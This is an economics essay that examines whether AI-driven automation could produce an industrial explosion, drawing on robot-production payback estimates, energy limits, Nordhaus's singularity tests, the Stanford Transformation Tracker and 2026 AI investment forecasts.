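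Y = F(L + K, H + Ψ),

where L is physical labour, K is physical capital, H is human cognitive work and Ψ is digital software.

The plus signs mean that people and machines are substitutes within each group. A forklift can replace a porter, and a program can replace the dispatcher who tells the porter where to go. But hardware and software are complements, because making anything takes both an action and instructions for it. A bakery with one oven is limited by that oven's capacity, however many recipes it has.

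Programs cost almost nothing to copy, so once they can do all cognitive work, hardware becomes the scarce input. Suppose human and digital software together earn 60% of income, roughly what the paper's US figures for 2019 imply. By Jones and Tonetti's formula for perfected tasks, unlimited software would then multiply output by 2.5 if σ is 0.5, or by 1.5 if σ is 0.3. Any further growth would have to come from more hardware.

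In the long run, this is another version of the AK case, in which output grows as fast as people accumulate machines. Growiec and colleagues suggest that output could double every two to three years, as processing power and data volume do now. But computers are the fastest-growing kind of hardware. In their US data, physical capital as a whole grew by 2.8% a year from 1968 to 2019, which means it doubled every 25 years. That rate is also a poor guide to growth under automation, because people still had to operate the machines. Growiec and colleagues also assume that energy and raw materials never run short, so their model can't show how fast an automated economy could expand.

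### How long a power system takes to copy itself

A more direct approach is to ask how long equipment takes to produce its own equivalent. If a power system takes T years to generate the energy needed to build a copy of itself, and all of that energy goes into building more capacity, the system grows at a continuous rate of 1/T and doubles every 0.69 × T years. The doubling time is shorter than T because new capacity starts to contribute before the full copy is complete.

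Damon Binder of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving estimates such payback times in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts. He puts the payback time for solar power in an all-electric economy at 1.57 years, counting the inputs to the panels and the inputs to those inputs. Solar capacity could then grow at a rate of at most 1/1.57, or 0.64 a year, which would double it every 13 months.

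This assumes that new panels start working immediately. If they take L years to build and connect, the growth rate λ satisfies

λ = (1/T) × e^(−λL).

A six-month delay lowers λ to 0.50 and raises the doubling time to 17 months. A two-year delay raises the doubling time to 25 months. Delays matter more in a fast-growing economy because the unfinished equipment could otherwise have been building more equipment.

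Machines also wear out. In *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026), a stock of robots that build robots grows only if they build new ones faster than old ones wear out. A robot that lasts five years and builds one robot every six years doesn't replace itself, so the stock shrinks.

### Estimates of an industrial explosion

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from the return on investing in robots. If robots' earnings paid for more robots, and factory construction were not a bottleneck, the number of robots could double in months. Forethought calls this a soft lower bound on growth, because high returns would also attract outside investment. It suggests that with more advanced technology, robots might copy themselves as fast as fruit flies do. Duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in less than two days.

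But an investor's payback time is a poor measure of how fast robots can multiply. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that does $30-an-hour work around the clock earns about $263,000 a year and pays for itself in six weeks. It earns that much only while labour costs $30 an hour, and six weeks of earnings don't produce the furnaces and machine tools needed to build another robot. The comparison with living things has a problem too. Some algae double every couple of hours, but Binder points out that they can't generate electricity, maintain a large, stable structure or move energy over long distances.

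Binder instead counts physical inputs, using US government tables for 2017 that show what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He replaces every worker with robots and computers, keeps all other production methods the same, and calculates which mix of industries would grow fastest. The table shows his results converted into doubling times, with each row adding an assumption to those in the row above.

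| Assumption | Factories run as now | Factories run around the clock, with maintenance breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free and all output is reinvested | 14 months | 10 months |
| Robots and computing cost money | 15 months | 11 months |
| Mining gets harder and other energy replaces fossil fuels | 16 months | 12 months |
| Equipment takes one month to become productive, buildings six | 18 months | 14 months |
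| People consume part of the output | 36 months | 26 months |

These figures describe physical output rather than GDP, because prices would change too much for GDP to be a useful guide. The last row, with factories running around the clock, gives growth of 38% a year. The price-performance of AI chips has been growing at a similar rate, 49% a year, but this is a coincidence, because Binder assumes no technical progress after automation.

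The cost of computing has little effect on the results. Even if robots and computing were both free, the doubling time in the second column would fall only from 11 months to 10. Cheap computing affects when machines can replace people, but after that the economy grows only as fast as its slower heavy industries. This is evidence against the fourth premise as stated, even though the growth rate is very high.

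Expensive machine labour would matter more. Binder's earlier tables show that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to 18, although he writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that such an increase would not affect growth significantly. He relies on an estimate of how much computing matches a human brain that is uncertain by four orders of magnitude, so a tenfold error is quite possible.

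Other choices make the estimates too cautious. An automated factory needs no offices or canteens, and in an economy that doubles every year, cheap equipment that wears out quickly is a better investment than equipment built to last 30 years. Older methods would also become attractive, because they used more labour and fewer machines. With such changes, Binder puts the doubling time at four to eight months.

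*Toward deep automation* argues against basing estimates on humanoid robots because mass production mostly uses simpler machines. If a device that makes a single motion costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, a chain of such devices does 1,000 times as much work per dollar. This would make mass production much cheaper than humanoid prices suggest, but it would not speed up Binder's economy much because labour is already a small part of its costs.

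Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That is fair, since the tables don't cover whether engineers will manage to automate every job in a copper mine or whether governments will let them. But they do show that a forecast of slow growth after full automation needs some explanation other than the time it takes to make machines.

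### Starting from today's factories

Machinery makes up 17% of output in the economy Binder calculates, compared with 1.1% of US output today, so people would first have to build a great many machine tools and metal plants. Binder models this change while keeping consumption at or above its present level. Energy production, the slowest of the important industries, takes four to five years to double under most plausible assumptions about saving and construction delays. If people save half of output and new equipment takes six months to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

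Growth rates in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of the starting point. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates worldwide production of each kind of robot in 2025 and how fast it had grown since 2022. The table compares these figures with Epoch AI's estimates for computing.

| | Made in 2025 | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 16,000 | 300% | 6 months |
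| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 130% | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 29% | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 22% | 3.5 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 9% | 8 years |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold | | 150% | 9 months |
| Price-performance of AI chips | | 49% | 1.7 years |

Production of humanoid robots is growing faster than computing, but it started from almost nothing, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Robotic arms already do useful work in car and electronics factories, but their production is growing much more slowly than the price-performance of chips.

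Demand for robots would surge if they could do most manual work. Denain and Rivière looked at how production responded to earlier emergencies. US output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber output grew 4.65-fold a year, but the industry still took four years to build from almost nothing.

The main bottleneck in making humanoid robots is the precision gears in their joints. The world makes enough of these gears for about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of them were used for that purpose. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, production could plausibly reach 5–10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Ten million robots working almost non-stop would supply about as many hours as 40 million full-time workers. The forecast doesn't include robots that help to build robots, which would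 speed up production once enough of them were at work.

A robot factory takes at best six to nine months to build in China, and more than two years in most Western countries. Chip factories also need a long period of testing and adjustment after construction. A commenter on Binder's first post thought chip production could plausibly be the main bottleneck but probably wouldn't prevent fast growth. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so the chip industry could make up for long delays by expanding early, but he acknowledged he had not studied this in detail. His answer is more convincing for an economy that has been growing fast for years than for the first few years after AGI, when every industry would want chips from the same few factories.

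Acquiring know-how is another source of delay. A book review in American Affairs argues that countries gain production knowledge through long practice and can't rederive it from first principles once they lose it. An AI system could copy such knowledge to every factory once it had been gained at one, but gaining it there would still require making things.

Electricity is already a constraint in some places. Data centres use 21% of Ireland's electricity, according to Scientific American, which also reports that utilities are building power plants for single data-centre projects. If the trends in Epoch AI's figures continue, with the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter growing 2.5-fold a year and their energy efficiency improving by 40% a year, each quarter's chips will need about 1.8 times as much power as those sold a year earlier. The power needed by new chips would then double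 every 14 months, whereas the total energy supply would take four to five years to double for the first time even in Binder's automated economy. AI companies can keep going for a while by taking a larger share of the existing supply, as they have in Ireland, but their power use can't outgrow the total supply indefinitely.

### Can resource use fall as fast as output rises?

Nordhaus considers the objection that physical laws rule out very fast growth, since every process needs some energy and materials. He replies that the amount needed per unit of output can in theory fall as fast as output rises. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, needed about 55 watts to perform one operation per second. By Nordhaus's figures, a recent desktop performed 10 trillion operations per second on 75 watts, so energy use per operation had fallen by a factor of about seven trillion, or 43 halvings.

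Steel's energy use is much harder to reduce. Iron ore is iron bound to oxygen, and separating them takes a minimum energy per kilogram that no technology can lower. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum, according to Binder, and decades of engineering have barely changed this. Energy use per tonne can therefore halve about once more. If steel output grew by 10% a year, that halving would offset seven years of growth. Melting scrap takes less energy, but an economy that doubles every year has far too little old steel to supply its new factories.

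People could also use less steel in each bridge or machine. But a bridge can't shrink the way a transistor can, because it still has to carry the same trucks.

Food also has a minimum, because a person needs about 10 million joules of food energy a day, or a little over 100 watts. Farmers can cut waste and use less land and fertiliser, but they can't reduce how much energy the body needs. Nordhaus's reply is hardly necessary here, however, because people don't eat ten times as much when they become ten times as rich. Food production can therefore grow slowly without holding back the rest of the economy, as long as everyone gets enough.

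Transport lies between steel and computing in its scope for saving energy. An electric car uses roughly a third as much energy per kilometre as a petrol car, but this is a one-time gain, and pushing a vehicle through the air at a given speed always takes some energy. Growiec and colleagues note that much industrial progress came from making vehicles and machines move faster, and that those gains are largely exhausted. Replacing a business trip with a video call saves nearly all the energy, but physical goods such as bricks still have to be transported.

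Nordhaus's reply therefore works well for information but poorly for goods that must have a certain mass or strength. It could still hold for the whole economy if people spent a growing share of their income on things that need little energy, such as films, designs and medical advice. But if these are poor substitutes for houses and travel (σ below 1), energy-intensive goods will take a growing share of spending and slow growth. Growiec and colleagues also argue that some output must always be material, at least to keep human bodies and machines running.

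The same reasoning explains why their model doesn't lead to a singularity. They assume that ideas can improve without limit but that the energy efficiency of physical work can't, so output eventually grows at a constant rate instead of accelerating.

### Limits on speed and limits on size

Energy use can't grow exponentially forever on a finite planet. People now use about 18 terawatts (trillion watts). Binder estimates that solar panels covering all the world's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, or about 330 times current use. That is only 8.4 doublings. At 2% growth a year, energy use would reach this limit in about 290 years. If it doubled every year, it would do so in less than nine. Using all the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, roughly 120,000 terawatts, would allow only about four more doublings.

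Some materials would run short earlier. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, which Binder's panel design requires, would run out at around 100 terawatts, and tin at around 1,000. Engineers could extract iodine from seawater and design panels without caesium. Copper would become a serious problem only near the top of the range. Covering all land with panels would take about 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, and geologists estimate total resources at 1.5 billion.

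All of these limit how large the economy can become, while payback times and construction delays limit how fast it can grow. The two kinds of limit can change independently. For example, Binder sketches a lightweight solar power system, designed to last only one year, that could double in about two weeks. It depends on abundant robot labour and on a type of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet make at scale. Even if it worked perfectly, it would not add land or sunlight, so energy use would only stop growing sooner.

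Resource depletion can slow growth. According to Binder, building the equipment for an economy four times as large as today's would use up most of the world's oil. The economy could then switch to solar or nuclear power, but those take more capital to build. In his tables, with factories running around the clock, the doubling time rises from 11 months with fossil fuels to 17 with nuclear power and 18 with solar power and batteries.

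Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* argues that progress in software, chip technology and chip production must each level off eventually, and that diminishing returns or regulation could slow it much sooner.

Human demand might level off before production reaches any physical limit. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. Growth beyond that would need new things for people to want, or a contest such as an arms race, in which governments build machines mainly because their rivals do.

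## What economic data and forecasts show in 2026

Energy and materials leave room for the economy to double several times, so they do not rule out an acceleration in the next few decades. If growth had already begun to accelerate, economic statistics should show it. In mid-2026, they showed a boom in spending on AI but no clear rise in growth from using it.

### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus built a growth model in which computing replaces labour and worked out what it implies for six economic statistics. In a 2017 draft, he checked each implication against US data that ended between 2012 and 2015.

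| Statistic | What it should do before a take-off | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Be above 1 | Close to 1, possibly on either side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rise | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rise towards 100% | Up by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Weakly positive |
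| Capital relative to output | Rise ever faster | Falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rise towards 100% | Rising slowly, with intellectual property growing fastest | Weakly positive |
| Productivity growth outside the computer industry, as a sign of unmeasured gains | Rise | No general acceleration | Negative |

Nordhaus counts growth above 20% a year as a singularity. His simulation reaches that rate once capital earns about 80% of income. Capital's share of income was about 40% and rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, so if it kept rising at that pace it would reach 80% around 2100, plus or minus 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century to reach 80% of all capital.

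These dates are very rough. If the trend starts in 1990 instead of 2000, capital's share rose by about 0.2 percentage points a year, and at that pace the wait is 200 years. A straight line also assumes that the share will keep rising at the same pace, although the tests are meant to detect acceleration. The rise may also have little to do with computers. Nordhaus counts all income except labour compensation as capital income, including the earnings of self-employed business owners, and he notes that some analysts attribute much of the increase to housing or measurement errors.

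Futurism described an early version of the paper with seven tests, two of them positive. The 2021 article has the same six tests as the draft and also concludes that the singularity is not near. In the excerpt in *Professor Nordhaus*, Nordhaus calls this conclusion tentative and says the tests can give early warning.

### The Transformation Tracker

In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a regularly updated successor to these tests, first called the Takeoff Tracker. The lab kept Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share, and added others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* explains the method.

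It dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to produce and interpret. It also dropped unmeasured productivity gains, which no official series covers, but plans to add them later using its own research.

The lab left out the ratio of capital to output because a take-off could move it either way. Nordhaus expects it to rise. Both can be right, because the result depends on how fully statisticians adjust capital for quality. In his simulation, capital's share of income doubles from 40% to 80% only if quality-adjusted capital grows 32-fold relative to output. The number of machines per unit of output could still fall, since each machine would do far more. A statistic that adjusts only partly for quality could therefore rise or fall.

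To identify unusual readings, the lab fits a straight-line trend to each series up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measures how far and for how long the series tends to stray from it. It then simulates many possible values for later years, all centred on the trend's level in 2010. A reading at or above the 95th percentile of these values counts as strong evidence of a transformation, one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory.

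| Evidence on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information equipment as a share of all business equipment; software relative to research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; capital's share of income along the supply chain, both for electronics and for the industry where it is highest |
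| Contradictory | None |

The lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation. It rated two indicators strong but describes both as continuing their historical upward trends. These ratings are less impressive than they look because they measure change since 2010, so a series that keeps rising at its old pace will eventually be rated strong. Capital's share, for example, rising at 0.47 percentage points a year, would be 7.5 points above its 2010 level by 2026 without any acceleration.

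Six of the 12 indicators are mild or strong. If nothing had changed since 2010, each would have a 20% chance of such a reading, so we would expect two or three to get one by chance. Six would be surprising if the indicators were independent, but several measure related things. None of the six measures output or productivity.

Supply-chain indicators track how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital, counting the wages and profits of every supplier. For electronics, this share is flat or falling slightly. If it reached 100%, machines would be making machines without labour anywhere in the supply chain, which is the feedback loop in the fastest growth models. That loop could appear in one industry long before it affected national averages, so these indicators could reveal it earlier than national data.

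### Building data centres and using AI

Most of AI's visible effect on GDP so far comes from construction and equipment. Building a data centre adds to GDP in the year of construction, even if nobody ever uses it. Only productivity gains from using AI would show that economic output grows along with computing.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

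| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, $ billion | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Relative to US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

These totals include warehouses, offices and data centres abroad, so they overstate AI investment in the United States. Epoch AI estimated AI investment alone at about 0.8% of GDP in early 2026.

Investment adds directly to growth only while it is rising, so AI spending will stop contributing once it levels off, even at $1 trillion a year. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate by Pantheon Macroeconomics that AI spending accounted for 0.4 percentage points of the 2.2% growth in US GDP over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. Without it, corporate investment in equipment would have fallen. If the 2026 forecast is right, the five companies' spending will rise by another $374 billion, equal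 to 1.2% of US GDP. The boost to US growth will be smaller, because some of the money goes on foreign data centres and imported chips. Still, a strong quarter such as the third quarter of 2026, when output grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, may partly reflect construction.

Gains from using AI are much harder to find. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far, although they expect it to become large. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think the causes mostly predate generative AI.

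Older kinds of software are a likely cause of the acceleration in US labour productivity. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) date the acceleration to after 2017, about five years before ChatGPT, and attribute roughly half of it to making and using software. Industries that produce software are only about 6% of the nonfarm economy but contributed more than 40% of the acceleration in total factor productivity. This modestly supports the fourth premise, since a small, fast-improving industry had an outsized effect on the total.

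The AI industry's sales are small next to its spending. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that worldwide revenue from AI software and services was about $72 billion in 2025, while AI chips alone brought in $180 billion. But sales are growing extremely fast. According to Second Thoughts' *Anecdotes Everywhere, Evidence Almost Nowhere* (2026), annualised revenue at the AI company Anthropic rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $47 billion by mid-2026. At that pace it would exceed the world economy by the end of 2029, so growth had to slow. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports quarterly growth of 47%, down from 144% the quarter before, though 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue nearly fivefold in a year. Revenue is evidence that customers think AI is worth paying for, but it doesn't measure how much more they produce with it.

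The boom has also made some computing more expensive. Carollo and colleagues report sharp price rises for memory chips and other inputs to data centres. Software prices have risen too, possibly in part because of new AI features. Together, these increases were large enough to raise headline inflation.

### Forecasts with and without AGI

The lowest forecasts come from adding up AI's effects on individual tasks. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by a total of about 0.7% over ten years. His method multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI will affect by the average saving on that work. For example, a saving of 14% on 5% of the economy gives 0.7%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same framework in *AI and Growth* (2024) with their own reading of the evidence, and estimated that AI would add 0.07 to 1.24 percentage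 points a year to productivity growth, with a median of 0.68. Neither forecast assumes AGI, and a method that starts from the tasks AI can do today would miss most of AGI's effect.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares a future with AGI to one without it. In "Tool World", AI only helps people, while in "Agent World", AI systems do any job at least as well as people, and companies can run more of them by buying more computing. Across 1,000 simulations of 2025 to 2045, growth averages 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, compared with 1.8% with no AI.

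Sytsma reports that Agent World's economy ends up 3.6 times as large as Tool World's on average. But growing at 5.8% instead of 2.0% for 20 years would make an economy only 2.1 times as large. The average is higher because output explodes in a few simulations. The median growth rates, 4.6% and 2.0%, give a ratio of about 1.7, which better represents a typical run.

The results depend most on how many AI workers a unit of computing can support and how much of GDP goes into computing. Sytsma lets the number of workers vary 1,000-fold and calls the evidence for it highly speculative. But the simulations use a cautious assumption about price-performance, that computing gets 15% cheaper each year, or about five times cheaper in a decade. At the 49% annual gain in price-performance that Epoch AI measured for recent AI chips, computing would get 54 times cheaper in a decade.

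Wachter and Wachter work backwards from investment. They assume that companies expect at least to break even, and calculate how much more productive AI capital must have become to justify their spending. Spending of $155 billion in 2022, on equipment that loses a quarter of its value each year, implies a starting stock of $620 billion. If productivity rises by a factor of M, companies want M times as much capital, so between 2024 and 2027 they must spend

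620 × [0.25 + (M − 1) + 0.75M] billion dollars.

The three terms cover one year of wear on the old stock, the expansion, and three years of wear on the larger stock. Actual and projected spending of $2,452 billion gives M = 2.7. The AI sector made up about 3% of output before the boom, so an M of 2.7 raises GDP by about 5%.

The 2026 forecast and the 2027 estimate make up three-quarters of the $2,452 billion. If spending had stopped growing after 2025, M would be 1.7 and the gain in GDP about 2%. Executives can also be wrong about what their investments will earn. Wachter and Wachter compare the risk to the overbuilding of fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s. They add that companies competing for the same customers may each build for a market that only one of them can win.

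They assume a 50% chance of another productivity jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. The extra GDP by 2030 is 5% with no more jumps, 20% with one and 58% with two. They call the last case a singularity, although GDP stays finite. They chose the 50% odds to represent maximum uncertainty, so the range illustrates possible outcomes more than it predicts them.

The table converts these estimates to extra growth per year.

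| Forecast | Assumes AGI? | Extra growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | No | 0.07 (productivity only) |
| Aghion and Bunel | No | 0.07 to 1.24 (productivity only) |
| Sytsma, Tool World | No | 0.2 |
| Sytsma, Agent World | Yes | 4.0 on average, 2.8 at the median |
| Wachter and Wachter, no further jumps | No | 0.8 |
| Wachter and Wachter, one further jump | Not explicitly | 2.6 |
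| Wachter and Wachter, two further jumps | Not explicitly | 6.8 |

Some people in the industry expect much faster growth. Wachter and Wachter quote Elon Musk's May 2026 prediction that the economy will probably double in five or six years, which means growth of 12–15% a year. Musk also expects digital intelligence to exceed that of all humans combined within five years.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about when AGI will arrive, if it does, and forecasts of that date differ by about two decades. Wachter and Wachter report that in March 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, was about 2028. In a survey published in 2024, 2,778 AI researchers as a group estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

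### Whether the data could miss a threshold

AGI might be a threshold that economic data cannot reveal in advance. In the weak-link models, growth can look normal until machines do nearly every task. Capital's share of income might give no warning either, since workers in the simulation by Aghion and colleagues still receive most of the income at that point. Nordhaus's tests give early warning only if change is gradual and σ stays constant, as it does in his model.

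A commenter in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the 2021 article, nevertheless counts slow growth as evidence against an early take-off. The commenter argues that periods of acceleration and stagnation both tend to last, so some 40 years of relative stagnation should make the expected date at least 20 to 40 years later. That pattern comes from a history in which growth depended on human population, as the commenter partly concedes, so it is weak evidence about machines that could multiply much faster than people.

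Normal growth figures are therefore a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, but they would reveal a large effect soon after it began. Suppose growth averages 2% a year and varies at random with a standard deviation of 2 points. An increase of d points then stands out, at two standard errors, after about

(4/d)² years.

If growth immediately rose by 4 percentage points, the average gain in Agent World, the change would be clear in GDP figures after one year. A rise of 1 point would take 16 years to detect, and the 0.2-point rise in Tool World would take 400. GDP figures can therefore rule out a large take-off that has already started, but they will not resolve the disagreement between Acemoglu and more optimistic users of the same method.

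Other statistics should move earlier. Robots, power plants and chip factories take years to build, so orders and investment would surge before output did. Interest rates could rise before AGI exists, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. The lab considers real interest rates mild evidence, since they are high but within their historical range.

But low interest rates would not prove that investors expect slow growth. In one of Wachter and Wachter's calculations, the AI sector comes to dominate the economy and long-run growth averages about 7% a year, but the risk-free rate rises by only half a percentage point. The growth comes in rare, unpredictable jumps, which keeps demand for safe assets high.

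### The price of renting AI capital

Bontadini and colleagues propose tracking AI capital's share of income alongside its rental price. AI capital means models, data and the computers that run them, and its rental price is the cost of using a fixed amount of AI capability for a given time. If the rental price halves relative to wages, AI capital's income rises by 19% relative to labour's when σ between the two is 1.25, and falls by 16% when σ is 0.75. A falling rental price alone shows only that AI is getting cheaper. If AI capital's share rose across ordinary industries as the price fell, that would be evidence that AI was replacing labour and that the fourth premise was starting to hold. If both fell, that would point to weak links.

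Official statistics poorly measure both the spread of AI capital and its rental price. Statisticians record an investment when a hospital buys its own server, but a purchase of services when it pays an AI company for access to a model. In the second case, the income from the AI capital appears in the AI company's accounts. AI can therefore spread through the economy while its measured income stays concentrated in a few technology firms. Official price indexes also miss much of the improvement in AI, so they understate how fast the rental price is falling.

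Firms have to reorganise before they can use AI well, so the share of income may respond years after the price falls. A low early estimate of σ could therefore mean that AI is a poor substitute for workers, or just that firms have not finished adapting. Bontadini and colleagues' results don't settle which. Their trial price index suggests that AI will spread widely, but their estimates of how firms respond to prices fit an economy with weak links and too little reorganisation.

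Wachter and Wachter estimate that the investment boom will bring the five companies' capital stock to about $1.67 trillion once they have adjusted to the productivity jump. With a required return of 15% and depreciation of 25%, that stock must earn about $670 billion a year, around $420 billion more than the 2022 stock had to earn. If the companies don't earn that much by the end of the decade, they will have overestimated what AI can do or how much customers will pay for it.

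High AI profits could come at the expense of other companies, so they would not prove that economic output grows with computing power. Productivity growth outside the technology industry would be better evidence, especially if it continued after data-centre spending levelled off. The strongest evidence against the fourth premise would be several years in which AI could do most desk work cheaply, firms had time to reorganise around it, and productivity in the rest of the economy still grew at its old rate.
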